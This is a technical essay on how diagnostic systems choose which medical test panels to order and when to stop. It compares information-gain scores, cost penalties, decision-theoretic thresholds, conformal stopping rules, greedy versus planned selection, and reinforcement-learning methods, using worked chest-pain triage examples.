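Suppose a $1 questionnaire would yield 0.030 nats. Its ratio of 0.030 nats per dollar is higher than the infection panel's 0.0216, so a system that ranks by ratio starts with the questionnaire. At λ = 0.005, the questionnaire's difference score is 0.025 and the infection panel's is 0.166, so ranking by difference puts the panel first. With plenty of money, the order hardly matters. With a hard budget of $10, the system that ranks by ratio has $9 left after the questionnaire and can't afford the infection panel.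 But if ten such questionnaires were available on unrelated matters, ranking by ratio would make better use of the $10.

Such cases may be rare. Bingham compared the two scores on 600 small problems with prices that differed by up to a factor of 20. When he used the same stopping rule for both, they led to the same tests every time, and their results on hospital records were nearly identical. He prefers the difference because λ is then a shadow price, and he doesn't claim it performs better.

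Using a ratio has theoretical support when mistakes must be extremely rare. Nitinawarat and Veeravalli (2013), in *Controlled Sensing for Sequential Multihypothesis Testing with Controlled Markovian Observations*, prove that as the permitted error rate approaches zero, the cheapest policy maximises discrimination per unit of cost. Discrimination is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the results expected under the leading diagnosis and those expected under the rival hardest to exclude.

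For a patient whose leading diagnosis is muscle strain, the divergences are:

| | Strain against pneumonia | Strain against embolism |
|---|---|---|
| Infection panel ($10) | 1.15 | 0.23 |
| Clot panel ($15) | 0.08 | 1.50 |

Each panel is good at excluding one rival but poor at excluding the other, so the cheapest way to reach near-certainty is to use both, with the infection panel making up about 61% of the queries and the clot panel 39%. This calculation doesn't use the prior probabilities, so the rarity of embolism doesn't reduce the clot panel's share as it reduces the panel's EIG. However, the theorem assumes that the investigator can repeat each test as often as necessary and get independent evidence every time. A triage patient has each panel at most once, so the result doesn't show that EIG divided by price is the better score for triage.

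### When the system buys nothing

If λ is above 0.0216 nats per dollar, even the infection panel has a negative score at the start. The system then orders no tests and uses only the prior probabilities, so it diagnoses every chest-pain patient with a muscle strain. That diagnosis is right for 70% of them but misses every case of pneumonia and embolism.

Researchers call this failure "collapse". According to Bingham, a one-step system collapses if no panel has a positive score at the first step. On his hospital data, the system bought no panels for any patient once the cost penalty λ reached 0.05.

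A penalty that works in one clinic can cause collapse in another. Suppose 98% of patients at a walk-in clinic have a muscle strain, 1.5% have pneumonia and 0.5% have an embolism. The initial entropy is only 0.109 nats, so no panel can have a larger expected gain than that. The infection panel's expected gain falls to 0.021 nats, while its penalty at λ = 0.005 is still 0.050. The system therefore orders no tests, although one patient in 50 has a serious condition.

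A budget alone does not prevent collapse, since a system can stay under a $30 cap by spending nothing. Bingham makes this point, but elsewhere he credits the hard budget with keeping some of the systems he tested from collapsing. This is probably because of how they were trained, since he says their developers combined a hard budget with a penalty for stopping early. That penalty gives a system a reason to order tests, which a cap alone does not. Removing the price charge also prevents collapse, as in the hard-budget experiments by Schütz and colleagues.

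### What counts as a cost

Bingham prices his panels at the 2026 payment rates of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. They cost up to $80.46 each, and a full set costs $408.80. Fees are easier to find than the other burdens of testing, which include staff time, delayed treatment, discomfort and, for some tests, exposure to radiation. Schütz and colleagues add the loss of privacy.

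Wang measures the cost of tests in millilitres of blood. Routine draws in intensive care take 5.1 to 8.5 ml in each monitoring period, which contributes to anaemia and the need for transfusions. Wang also tried the system with clinical prices and with equal prices for all panels. This changed the mix of panels but hardly affected the system's ability to distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients.

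A hospital can combine several costs by converting them all to dollars. If it values an hour's delay at $30 and the clot panel takes an hour, the panel's cost rises from $15 to $45, and its score after a negative infection panel falls from −0.032 to −0.182. Alternatively, the hospital can give each resource its own budget and its own λ, measured in units such as nats per millilitre of blood or nats per minute. This avoids putting a dollar value on a patient's pain.

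The formulas above add up the cost of every test, which is reasonable for fees, blood and radiation. When tests in a panel run at the same time, however, the penalty for delay should use the duration of the slowest test rather than the sum, since two one-hour tests run together take one hour.

The harm from delay also depends on the diagnosis, because an hour's wait does little harm to a patient with a strained muscle but may kill one with an embolism. A fixed cost per test can't represent this difference. *Universal Scheme for Optimal Search and Stop* (Nitinawarat and Veeravalli, 2014) includes a version of its result in which a test's cost may vary with the true hypothesis.

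### Who sets the penalty

Bingham points out that a hospital can change λ without retraining the system, because the program uses λ only to score the panels. A manager could therefore cut spending just by changing λ, but this would also change which patients get which tests, so clinicians should take part in the decision.

Few of them will have a view on whether a nat is worth $200, but they can judge how a setting affects patients. Of 100 chest-pain patients, 71 have a negative infection panel, and 3 of those have an embolism. Clot panels for all 71 would cost $1,065 and detect 95% of the embolisms, or about $370 per embolism detected, before the cost of following up about 21 false alarms. At λ = 0.005, the system does not order these clot panels.

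## When a result is worth having, and when to stop

At λ = 0.005, the penalised score stops the chest-pain patient's tests after a negative infection panel, when the probability of embolism is still 4.2%. Whether stopping there is sensible depends on how bad it is to miss an embolism and on what else the doctor could do, and the score includes neither.

The value of information is the expected improvement in the outcome of a decision that a test result allows. To calculate it, we need a list of possible actions and a loss for each combination of action and diagnosis:

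Value of information = R − Σᵣ P(r) R(r)

R is the expected loss of the best action under the current belief, and R(r) is the expected loss of the best action after result r.

### Scan, discharge or test first

Suppose the doctor can either discharge the patient or order a scan of the lung arteries. We assign a loss of 100 units to a missed embolism and 2 units to a scan, to account for its price, the radiation and the time it takes. To keep the example simple, we assume that the scan finds every embolism and that treatment then prevents the harm. If the probability of embolism is p, discharging the patient has an expected loss of 100p units, so scanning is better whenever p is above 2%.

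At a probability of 4.2%, the doctor should therefore scan this patient rather than discharge them. A third option is to order the clot panel and scan only if it is positive. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 patients with the same probability.

| Plan | Scans | Missed embolisms | Expected loss per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge everyone | 0 | 42 | 4.23 |
| Scan everyone | 1,000 | 0 | 2.00 |
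| Clot panel first, scan if positive | 342 | 2 | 0.89 |

The clot panel is worth 2.00 − 0.89 = 1.11 units before its price is subtracted. A positive result raises the probability of embolism to 11.8%, and a negative one lowers it to 0.3%, which is too low to justify a scan. The panel avoids 658 scans but misses about two embolisms that scanning everyone would find. That is roughly 310 scans avoided per missed embolism, more than the 50 scans that equal one miss under the assumed losses.

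To subtract the panel's price from its gain, the hospital needs a dollar value for each unit. At $100 a unit, the price equals 0.15 units and the net gain is 0.96 units. The panel would break even at only $13.60 a unit, yet the penalised score ruled it out.

### Testing and treatment thresholds

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, based the decision to test on two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the "testing threshold", the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment threshold", the doctor should treat without testing. The test is worthwhile only between the two, where its result determines whether to treat.

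*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) gives formulas for both. Let b be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, l the harm of treating one who doesn't, and c the cost of the test, all in the same units. Se and Sp are the test's sensitivity and specificity.

Testing threshold = [(1 − Sp) l + c] / [(1 − Sp) l + Se × b]

Test-treatment threshold = [Sp × l − c] / [Sp × l + (1 − Se) b]

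In the chest-pain example, scanning takes the place of treating. Scanning a patient with an embolism avoids a loss of 100 at a cost of 2, so b is 98. Scanning anybody else wastes 2, so l is 2. The clot panel has a sensitivity of 0.95 and, for patients with a negative infection panel, a specificity of about 0.685. With c at 0.15, the thresholds are 0.8% and 19.5%. The patient's probability of embolism, 4.2%, is well within this range.

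Emergency doctors have used the method for the same disease. *Clinical criteria to prevent unnecessary diagnostic testing in emergency department patients*, a 2004 article on suspected embolism, set the testing threshold for D-dimer, a blood marker of clotting, at 1.8%. From records of 3,148 patients at ten US hospitals, the researchers derived eight findings that would justify skipping the test.

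The thresholds depend heavily on the losses, even when a guideline doesn't mention any. In 2013, the European Society of Cardiology advised against testing for stable coronary artery disease (narrowed heart arteries) when its probability was below 15% or above 85%. It reasoned that the usual tests are about 85% accurate, so outside this range they would cause more wrong diagnoses than they prevented. Böttcher and Felder point out that this ignores the cost of testing and assumes that treating a sick patient does as much good as treating a healthy one does harm. If the good were twice the harm, the same formulas would give a range of 8% to 74%.

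The formulas also assume a test with a fixed cut-off between positive and negative. Many tests report a number, and the best cut-off changes with the patient's prior probability. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that ignoring this makes the range of prior probabilities that justify testing too narrow, so doctors underuse such tests. An ordinary negative clot panel can't make discharge the better choice for a patient with a prior probability of 25%, but an exceptionally low reading might.

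### Why EIG treats all confusions alike

EIG is a value of information, but for an unusual decision. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) explain in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* that it equals the expected reduction in loss when the "action" is to report a probability for every diagnosis and the loss is −ln of the probability reported for the true one. A system that gives the true diagnosis a probability of 4.2% has a loss of about 3.2 nats, whether that diagnosis is a fatal clot or a pulled muscle.

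After the negative infection panel, EIG would favour a perfect test for pneumonia over a perfect test for embolism, although embolism is more dangerous. The pneumonia test would yield 0.255 nats and the embolism test only 0.175, because pneumonia is more likely and its presence is therefore more uncertain.

The EIG formula also works with any other loss in place of the logarithmic one, with the expected loss of the best action replacing entropy as the measure of uncertainty. For the embolism decision, that expected loss is the smaller of 2 and 100p, and the formula gives the 1.11 units for the clot panel.

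This measure reverses the original ranking of the two panels. Before any tests, the probability of embolism is 5%, so the doctor should scan. The infection panel would change that probability to either 6.9% or 4.2%, and the doctor should scan in both cases. The infection panel is therefore worth nothing for this decision, despite its EIG of 0.216 nats. The clot panel, with an EIG of 0.054 nats, is worth 0.99 units. Allenbrand (2026), in *DECIDE-Lab*, proves that in general, before its cost is subtracted, a test has positive value only if at least one possible result would change the action.

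The infection panel does help with other decisions, such as whether to give antibiotics. Suppose giving antibiotics carries a loss of 1 unit and leaving pneumonia untreated carries a loss of 10, so that antibiotics are worth giving when the probability of pneumonia is above 10%. Without the panel, the doctor would give them to every patient like this one. A negative result lets the doctor withhold them, so using the panel reduces the average loss by 0.21 units. The clot panel doesn't affect this decision, because the probability of pneumonia stays above 10% after either result. If we can add the two kinds of loss together, the clot panel is still worth more than four times as much as the infection panel.

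#### When information does harm

If the doctor always takes the best action given their current beliefs, a free test result can't increase the expected loss. But a triage system often passes its results to people who follow a fixed protocol. Iqbal and Rainforth prove that more information can then make matters worse.

Suppose the department scans every patient whose probability of embolism is 5% or more and discharges the rest. Without any panel, the chest-pain patient is at exactly 5% and gets a scan, at a loss of 2 units. If the system orders the infection panel, a negative result lowers the probability to 4.2% and the department sends the patient home. The expected loss rises to 0.29 × 2 + 0.71 × 4.23 = 3.58 units. The panel's information is correct, but the 5% cut-off is too high for these losses. A hospital that can't change such a protocol should therefore score each panel by the actions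 its staff will take.

### Scores that include the decision

Böttcher and Felder compare whole sequences of tests. Their "incremental net benefit" is the value of information minus the expected cost and harm of testing. They consider three ways of combining results: treat if every test is positive, if any is, or if most are.

One application uses two blood markers for prostate cancer, free-to-total PSA and hK2, with ultrasound as a third test. If treatment is worthwhile above a 26% probability of cancer, the best plan for men whose initial probability is between 12% and 27% is to treat only if both blood tests are positive. Between 27% and 44%, the best plan is to rely on PSA alone. Between 44% and 63%, it is to treat if either blood test is positive. As the probability rises, missing a cancer becomes the larger concern, so the best plan requires less evidence before treatment.

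If treatment requires both tests to be positive, their order doesn't affect who is treated. It does affect the cost, because a negative first test makes the second unnecessary. At a 26% probability of cancer, hK2 is positive in about 30% of men and PSA in about 68%, so starting with hK2 avoids more second tests. The calculations assume that the tests are independent given disease status, which Böttcher and Felder acknowledge may not hold.

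Allenbrand, who works for the testing company Quest Diagnostics, updates the belief after each result and asks whether another test could still change the action. His main example is a patient with a 30% probability of bacterial sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor can give antibiotics or keep observing. A correct decision scores 100, unnecessary antibiotics score 45, and missed sepsis scores 0. With these scores, giving antibiotics is the better choice when the probability of sepsis is above 35.5%.

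| Strategy | Expected utility, after test costs |
|---|---|
| No test | 70.00 |
| Lactate only | 73.19 |
| Lactate, then procalcitonin | 80.52 |
| Procalcitonin only | 82.02 |

Procalcitonin, a marker of bacterial infection, costs 3 units, and lactate costs 1.5. A positive procalcitonin result raises the probability of sepsis to 61%, and a negative one lowers it to 11%. If the doctor then tested lactate, a positive result would move the 61% to 75% and a negative one would move it to 52%, both above the threshold. The 11% would move to 19% or 8%, both below it. The doctor should therefore stop after procalcitonin, even though lactate would still have a positive information score, about 0.027 nats after a positive procalcitonin.

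Starting with lactate, the cheaper test, saves no money in this example, because the doctor would need procalcitonin after either result. Allenbrand also notes that a larger penalty for missed sepsis can favour immediate treatment over further testing, because waiting for a result is risky. He describes the utilities as illustrative and hasn't calibrated the example to patient records, so it shows how the method works but gives no evidence that it improves care. His employer sells laboratory tests, though in this example the method recommends against a second test.

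A system can also account for harm earlier, when it ranks the possible diagnoses. *Reducing Emergency Diagnostic Uncertainty with TRACE* (Samadian, Chong and colleagues, 2026) ranks diagnoses by their frequency among past patients with similar vital signs and complaints, multiplied by an urgency score. If muscle strain had an urgency score of 1 and embolism 100, our patient's embolism would rank first at 4.2, ahead of muscle strain at 0.9. In a test on 2,501 emergency visits, adding the expected urgency of similar past cases to a machine-learning model raised its agreement with recorded triage levels from 60.5% to 70.5%.

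TRACE does not choose tests. Its urgency scores for diagnoses are crude because a program derived them from the wording of diagnosis codes. Agreement with recorded triage levels also can't show whether those levels were right.

### The case for information gain

Although losses matter, one reason to score tests by information is that people disagree about the losses. The review *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how to determine a treatment threshold, which varies with the weight that doctors and informed patients give to each risk.

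Asking people more carefully may not settle the matter. Sengupta and Panda (2026), in *How Clinicians Think—and What AI Can Learn From It*, argue that patients often form their preferences while answering. They may be able to say that they fear a stroke more than a daily pill, but not by what factor. If the expected losses of two actions are close, a small error in that factor can reverse the recommendation.

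If the loss from missing an embolism in the chest-pain patient is 50 units, the scanning threshold is 4.0% and a doctor without a clot panel should scan. If the loss is 45 units, the threshold is 4.4% and the same doctor should discharge the patient. When the panel is available, ordering it first is the best plan in both cases, and for any loss from about 21 to 550 units, given a scan at 2 units and the panel at 0.15. Allenbrand recommends reporting such ranges so that people who disagree about the exact loss can see whether their disagreement affects the choice of test.

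The other argument for EIG is that a result may help with decisions nobody has listed yet. A triage nurse doesn't know which treatments a specialist will consider tomorrow, and the infection panel may affect a patient's antibiotics, isolation and admission. A score that covers only the scan would leave all of these out. Also, if one test's results are a noisier version of another's, the less noisy test has at least as high an EIG and is at least as useful for every decision, whatever the loss function, provided the clinician takes the best action given the result.

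Decision-based scores can also encourage false confidence. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (Harikumar, 2026) found in experiments on synthetic and scientific data that methods using these scores can settle quickly on decisions that unmodelled effects would overturn. The paper proposes choosing measurements that keep the decision stable under plausible worst cases.

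These are good reasons to use EIG in research, or early in a consultation when the possible actions are still unclear, but weaker reasons to use it for deciding when a triage patient can go home. That decision is specific and has a few known dangers, and assigning a rough loss to a missed embolism is more realistic than treating all diagnoses as equally important, as EIG does.

### Comparing rules for when to stop

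The table applies five stopping rules to the chest-pain patient after the negative infection panel. The guarantees of the first four assume that the system's probabilities are correct.

| Stop when | At 4.2% embolism | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| No panel has a positive penalised score (λ = 0.005) | Stops | No single panel would bring enough expected information for its price |
| Entropy is below 0.45 nats | Stops | The leading diagnosis has a probability of at least 64% |
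| The probability of embolism is outside the testing range | Orders the clot panel | No single available test would reduce expected loss by more than it costs |
| Stopping is worth at least as much as continuing, in information minus cost | Stops | The best average result for a given way of choosing tests |
| A conformal set of diagnoses is small enough | Depends on past patients | The true diagnosis drops out of the set, at any stage, for at most a chosen share of patients |

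The score rule doesn't limit the chance of a dangerous error. That chance stays at 4.2% for the patient unless the hospital makes the clot panel mandatory.

An entropy limit does restrict the overall chance of error. Entropy is the average of −ln p over the diagnoses, so it can't be smaller than −ln of the highest probability. At 0.45 nats, the leading diagnosis must therefore have a probability of at least e^(−0.45), or 64%. But the limit doesn't restrict which diagnoses share the remainder. Probabilities of 85% for strain and 15% for embolism give an entropy of 0.423 nats, so the system would also stop there, with an even greater danger unresolved.

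A stopping rule with an action threshold takes the danger into account, but designers have to use the right threshold. At 4.2%, the patient is already above the 2% threshold for scanning, so a system that stopped as soon as one action was preferable would scan immediately and lose the clot panel's benefit. The testing range of 0.8% to 19.5% avoids this mistake because it is based on comparing acting now with testing first. After the clot panel, the patient is at 0.3% or 11.8%. No panel is left to order, so the doctor discharges the patient in the first case and scans in the second.

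When several tests are available, even this comparison can undervalue a test that is worthwhile only because of what it allows later. Cheng and Huan therefore optimise when to stop together with which experiments to run. They prove that, for any fixed way of choosing experiments, the best rule is to stop exactly when the reward for stopping is at least the expected value of continuing, including all later choices.

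A fixed cut-off can't reproduce this rule. In one simulation, the program stops when its accumulated reward reaches 1.8. One run reaches the cut-off after a single experiment and stops, missing larger rewards later, while another never reaches it and continues past its best point.

Learning when to stop is difficult because a program that has not yet learned to choose good experiments estimates that continuing has little value. It then stops early and never gets the training it needs to choose better ones. Cheng and Huan address this by forcing the program to continue at the start of training and gradually letting it decide when to stop. Their test problems include locating a source of contamination, but none are medical.

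Their reward is still information minus cost, which leaves out the harm of a missed embolism, and better planning can't correct that. With λ at 0.005 and only the clot panel left, the best rule would stop at 4.2%, as the simple score does. Allenbrand derives a stopping rule of the same form but with clinical utilities as the reward, which would correct the omission if the utilities were reasonable.

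#### Limiting errors without trusting the probabilities

Conformal prediction reports a set of diagnoses that are still plausible, rather than a single diagnosis, and uses past patients with known diagnoses to control how often the set misses the true one. *COINS* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) extends this to tests that arrive in stages. In its medical example, on skin disease, the system first examines clinical features and requests a biopsy only if the set of possible diagnoses is still too large.

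Calibrating each stage separately would not be enough. If the set misses the true diagnosis in 10% of patients at each of two stages, up to 20% of patients could have it missing at some point. COINS shares one error allowance across all the stages. With 99 past patients, one new patient and a limit of 10%, the procedure works like this:

1. Suppose that a particular diagnosis is true for the new patient, and add that patient to the other 99.
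2. At each stage, give every patient a score for how badly the diagnosis fits the results so far.
3. Exclude ten of the 100 patients over the whole process, for example four with the worst scores at the first stage and six of the remainder at the second.
4. Remove the supposed diagnosis from the set once the new patient is among those excluded.
5. Repeat this for every possible diagnosis.

When the supposed diagnosis is the true one, nothing distinguishes the new patient from the others in advance, so that patient has a 10% chance of being among the ten. This holds no matter when the system stops, and even if the classifier's probabilities are wrong. Poor probabilities make the sets larger, which leads to more tests.

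The guarantee requires the new patient to be exchangeable with the past ones, which roughly means they come from the same population. It could fail if a hospital calibrated the system on inpatients and then used it in triage. Li and colleagues offer a weighted version that allows for some differences between populations.

The 10% limit is also an average over all patients, which is a serious weakness for rare diseases. In our example, only 5% of chest-pain patients have an embolism, so a system could leave embolism out of every patient's set, miss every case and still meet the limit. A hospital could instead use only embolism patients to calibrate when the system rules out embolism. But to limit misses among them to 1%, it would need at least 99 recorded embolism cases before the method could rule out embolism for anyone.

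## Choosing one step at a time or planning ahead

The penalised score ranks panels for the next step only. A planning system would also take into account which panels might be worth ordering after each possible result. Planning is only worth the effort if choosing one step at a time gives much worse results than the best plan, and a computer can find better plans in practice.

### Why exact planning is out of reach

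A planner treats the consultation as a decision process. Each state is a set of results the patient could have so far, and in each state the system either stops or requests one of the remaining panels. The chest-pain patient has nine possible states: one with no results, four with a result from one panel, and four with results from both.

Let W(s) be the highest total of penalised scores that the system can still expect from state s. It is zero when no panels are left. Otherwise, it is the larger of zero, for stopping, and the best value over the remaining panels j of:

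EIGⱼ(s) − λcⱼ + Σᵣ P(r | s) W(s, r)

Here (s, r) is the state after result r. Greedy choice uses the same formula without the last term.

A program finds the best plan by working backwards from the states in which every result is known. At λ = 0.003, the clot panel scores −0.002 after a negative infection panel and 0.008 after a positive one, so W is 0 in the first state and 0.008 in the second. Starting with the infection panel is therefore worth 0.186 + 0.29 × 0.008 = 0.188 nats. If the clot panel comes first, the infection panel is worth ordering after either result, so every patient gets both panels and the plan is worth 0.187 nats. The best plan therefore starts with the infection panel, as greedy choice does.

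Planning ahead is difficult because there can be so many states to consider. A yes-or-no panel can be unrequested, positive or negative, so m panels have 3ᵐ states. Ten panels have 59,049 states, which a computer can handle easily, but the 30 panels in Bingham's hospital data would have about 206 trillion even if each had only two results. Ten panels of ten yes-or-no tests each would have about 10³⁰ states. Greedy choice only scores the remaining panels in the patient's current state. Bingham's program does this in about two seconds per patient for 30 panels.

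A planner could instead use the belief as the state, along with a list of the panels still available. But the number of possible beliefs also grows quickly with the number of diagnoses. If we round probabilities to whole percentages, there are 5,151 possible beliefs for three diagnoses and roughly 3 × 10²² for 21.

Wang (2015), in *Bayesian Optimal Sequential Multi-Hypothesis Testing in Exponential Families*, found an exception in which the best policy can be calculated exactly. Suppose a nurse repeats the same measurement, and each of 21 diagnoses implies a different average reading with the same spread. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, their number and total determine all 21 probabilities, so a planner can track two numbers instead of 20. Similar shortcuts exist for other common distributions, such as the binomial and the Poisson. In simulations, the exact policy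 did substantially better than a popular approximate one when the hypotheses were hard to tell apart and delay carried a heavy penalty. Triage rarely fits these conditions, because its panels measure different things and a patient usually has each panel only once.

### What greedy choice can guarantee

Greedy choice has a guarantee when tests have diminishing returns, a property that mathematicians call submodularity. Let f(A) be the expected information gain of a set of tests A. Then f is submodular if, whenever set A is contained in a larger set B and test j is in neither:

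f(A with j) − f(A) ≥ f(B with j) − f(B)

In other words, a test adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set that contains it.

Suppose all tests cost the same and we can choose k of them before seeing any results. If the information f is submodular and never falls when we add a test, the greedy set has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the information in the best set of k tests. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved this in 1978.

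The proof uses the gap between the best set's information and that of the tests chosen so far. Adding all k tests from the best set would close the gap, since extra tests never reduce information. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each of those tests on its own sum to at least the gap, so at least one test must gain 1/k of it or more. The greedy test gains at least as much. Each step therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap, and after k steps at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains, which is below 1/e. The guarantee is better for small k, at 75% of the best set's information for two tests and 70% for three.

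The guarantee is weaker when tests have different prices. Bingham cites a guarantee of about 32%, half of 63%, for ranking tests by information per dollar within a budget. But the ranking alone can fall short of this. In the earlier example with a $1 questionnaire and a $10 budget, it gets only 14% of the possible information. The usual safeguard is to compare the greedy set with the best single affordable test and keep the better one.

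#### Tests that are independent given the diagnosis

Information gain is submodular when tests are independent given the diagnosis. The proof uses the form of EIG that predicts the result from the diagnosis, applied to adding test j to set A:

Gain = H(result of j | results of A) − H(result of j | diagnosis)

The second term is the noise in test j. It is the same for every set A because, once we know the diagnosis, the other results give no further information about test j. The first term falls or stays the same as A grows, because having more results cannot make test j harder to predict on average. The gain from adding test j therefore also falls or stays the same.

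For example, once the infection panel's result is back, the average uncertainty about the clot panel's result drops from 0.665 to 0.657 nats, so the clot panel's average gain drops from 0.054 to 0.046 nats.

#### Where diminishing returns fail

Without independence, the noise term can also fall, possibly faster than the first term, as it did in two earlier examples. In the exclusive-or case, where a condition is present when exactly one of two findings is present, the first finding provides no information about the condition and the second provides 0.693 nats, so returns increase.

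This can make greedy choice arbitrarily bad. Suppose two other tests each gain 0.01 nats and we can run only two tests. Greedy choice selects those two and gains at most 0.02 nats, although the pair of findings would settle the diagnosis.

In the other example, the unknown is the sum of two independent measurements and some noise, each with a variance of 1. The sum has a variance of 3, which falls to 2 after one measurement and 1 after both. For normal distributions, the information gain is half the logarithm of the ratio of the variances:

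- First measurement: ½ ln(3/2) = 0.203 nats
- Second measurement: ½ ln(2/1) = 0.347 nats

The two measurements are independent until we know their sum, which is the quantity we want to learn. If the sum is high and one measurement is low, the other is probably high.

Bingham tested greedy choice on a version with eight such measurements, where the program could take only three. Greedy choice matched the best possible set at all twelve noise levels, and he suggests that this is because the program can calculate the effect of each measurement exactly. A simpler explanation is that the eight measurements are interchangeable, so every set of three is equally good. The experiment therefore can't show that greedy choice works well when there are increasing returns.

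When returns increase only slightly, a weaker guarantee replaces 1 − 1/e with 1 − e^(−γ), where γ is the smallest ratio, over all groups of tests, of the sum of the tests' separate gains to their joint gain. Among groups Bingham sampled from hospital records, the lowest ratio was 0.66, which would guarantee only 48%. The sample may have missed the worst group, so the true minimum, and therefore the guarantee, may be lower.

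#### Policies that respond to results

These guarantees apply to sets of tests chosen in advance, but a triage system receives each result before choosing the next panel. In 2011, Daniel Golovin and Andreas Krause extended the 63% guarantee to policies that use earlier results, under a condition called adaptive submodularity. This condition requires that a test's expected gain never rise as results come in, whatever they are, while ordinary submodularity only requires that it not rise on average.

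Bingham points out that information gain fails this condition for the same reason as before. In the sum example, the first measurement raises the second one's gain from 0.203 to 0.347 nats, whatever the first result is.

The condition can also fail when tests are independent given the diagnosis. In the chest-pain example, a positive clot panel raises the infection panel's gain from 0.216 to 0.231 nats, but a negative one lowers it to 0.192, and the average still falls. The effect is larger for rare diseases. Suppose a disease has a probability of 5%, and two conditionally independent tests each have a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. A positive result on the first test raises the second test's gain from 0.080 to 0.327 nats, because the diagnosis becomes much less certain. Doctors rely on this when they confirm a positive screening test with another test.

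This theorem therefore gives greedy EIG no general 63% guarantee, even with independent tests. Greedy EIG may still do well in practice. Bingham found that greedy choice matched the best fixed set of tests, after the cost penalty, on 97.3% of the 600 small problems mentioned earlier, and the largest shortfall was 0.160 nats. An adaptive plan could beat the best fixed set, however. The Lagrangian bound applies without submodularity, but it gives a number only for small problems.

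### Planning approximately

One way to plan is to look ahead at sets of tests. The AACO method, which Michael Valancius, Maxwell Lennon and Junier Oliva published in 2024, does this with records of past patients. Schütz and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Find the past patients whose results most resemble the current patient's results so far.
2. Draw a random sample of the possible sets of remaining tests.
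3. For each set, use the similar patients to estimate the prediction loss if those results were known, and add the cost of the tests.
4. Stop if ordering nothing has the lowest total. Otherwise, take the best set, order the one test in it that would reduce the loss most on its own, and start again.

This solves the exclusive-or problem, because the method scores the two findings as a pair. AACO is still approximate, because it scores fixed sets and so can't score a plan such as "order the clot panel only if the infection panel is positive". The last step also ignores prices. In one synthetic dataset, ten of the measurements had an equally informative copy at twice the price, and AACO sometimes bought the expensive copy.

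#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trial and error on stored cases, choosing which test results to reveal and receiving rewards that depend on its choices. In the standard version, each test subtracts its price times a penalty factor from the total reward, and stopping subtracts the prediction loss. The policy with the highest average total reward is then the best policy, and it captures all the benefits of planning ahead.

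However, the program learns little from each case because it receives a reward only when it stops testing. Many developers therefore add rewards along the way. Schütz and colleagues warn that this can push the program back towards greedy behaviour. One method in their benchmark, ODIN, rewards every query with the current probability of the correct answer. If one of three queries raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.8 and the others leave it unchanged, the program receives the extra 0.3 three times when that query comes first, but only once when it comes last.

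Kashani, Cohen and Shaham (2025), in *P-CAFE*, reward only the increase in probability, so that no gain is counted twice. They divide this increase by the test's price, which favours cheap tests. A $1 question that adds 0.05 gets a higher reward than a $10 panel that adds 0.30. They also train the classifier first and then freeze it, because the rewards would change if the classifier kept changing.

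*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cost-Effective Medical Diagnosis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced SM-DDPO, an influential program that orders whole laboratory panels. One part of the program fills in missing results with estimates, another predicts the outcome, and a third either picks the next panel or gives the final answer. Training alternates between the part that picks panels and the part that predicts.

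Yu and colleagues studied uncommon conditions, so a program could be right most of the time by always answering "no". They therefore maximise the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases that the program finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. F1 isn't a sum of rewards from individual patients, so ordinary reinforcement learning can't maximise it directly. They prove that the best policy for any average budget also maximises a weighted sum of true negatives, true positives and cost. They train the program with 190 combinations of weights, and the user picks the policy with the best F1 score within the budget.

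The table compares SM-DDPO with the best model that used every panel and the best that used the same two panels for everybody.

| Task | Every panel | Two fixed panels | SM-DDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal ferritin (iron stores) | 0.627 at $290 | 0.585 at $74 | 0.624 at $62 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.494 at $591 | 0.491 at $92 | 0.495 at $97 |
| Death from sepsis | 0.517 at $591 | 0.502 at $92 | 0.562 at $90 |

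The savings over ordering every panel are large, but planning contributes little to them in the kidney and sepsis tasks. The arterial blood gas panel accounts for $473 of the $591 total, so a hospital could cut the bill to $118 by never ordering it. In the kidney task, choosing panels for each patient hardly improved on two fixed panels. The sepsis result is more impressive, but the test set had only 579 patients, with about 84 deaths expected at the overall death rate.

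These results also can't show whether planning beats greedy choice, because the only other adaptive method in the main comparison is the reinforcement-learning program by Janisch and colleagues. It did badly on all three tasks, with an F1 score of 0.112 for sepsis. Yu and colleagues think it did badly because it uses one network both to choose tests and to learn rewards, which may make training unstable when positive cases are rare.

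### Comparing the methods

The 2026 version of *AFABench* compares greedy and planning methods directly. Schütz and colleagues test three greedy methods that estimate information gain in different ways, several reinforcement-learning methods, AACO, and two static methods that choose the same tests for everybody. In the main results, one shared classifier makes all the predictions, so no method can win just by having a better classifier.

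The benchmark has thirteen datasets. Four are synthetic, and the others include images, bank marketing data and four medical datasets: diabetes, chronic kidney disease, an HIV drug trial and deaths in intensive care. The medical datasets range from 400 people for kidney disease to about 92,000 for diabetes.

#### A task that greedy choice gets wrong

Schütz and colleagues designed one synthetic task, CUBE-NM, to show what greedy choice can miss. Each case belongs to one of eight classes. Its measurements come in blocks of ten, and only one block contains information about the class. A separate "context" feature identifies that block but contains no information about the class. Similarly, a doctor who asks a patient which leg hurts learns which leg to scan, but not whether a clot is more or less likely.

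The best policy checks the context first and then needs an average of 2.25 measurements from the right block, or 3.25 in total. Greedy choice never starts with the context, because checking it first gives zero information gain, so it searches the blocks one by one. With n blocks and no measurement noise, it needs an average of 13(2n + 1)/16 measurements.

| Number of contexts | Greedy choice | Best policy |
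|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.44 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 5.69 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 8.94 | 3.25 |

With three contexts, greedy choice therefore needs 5.69 acquisitions and the best policy needs 3.25. One sentence in the paper swaps these figures, but the theorem and its proof give them as stated here.

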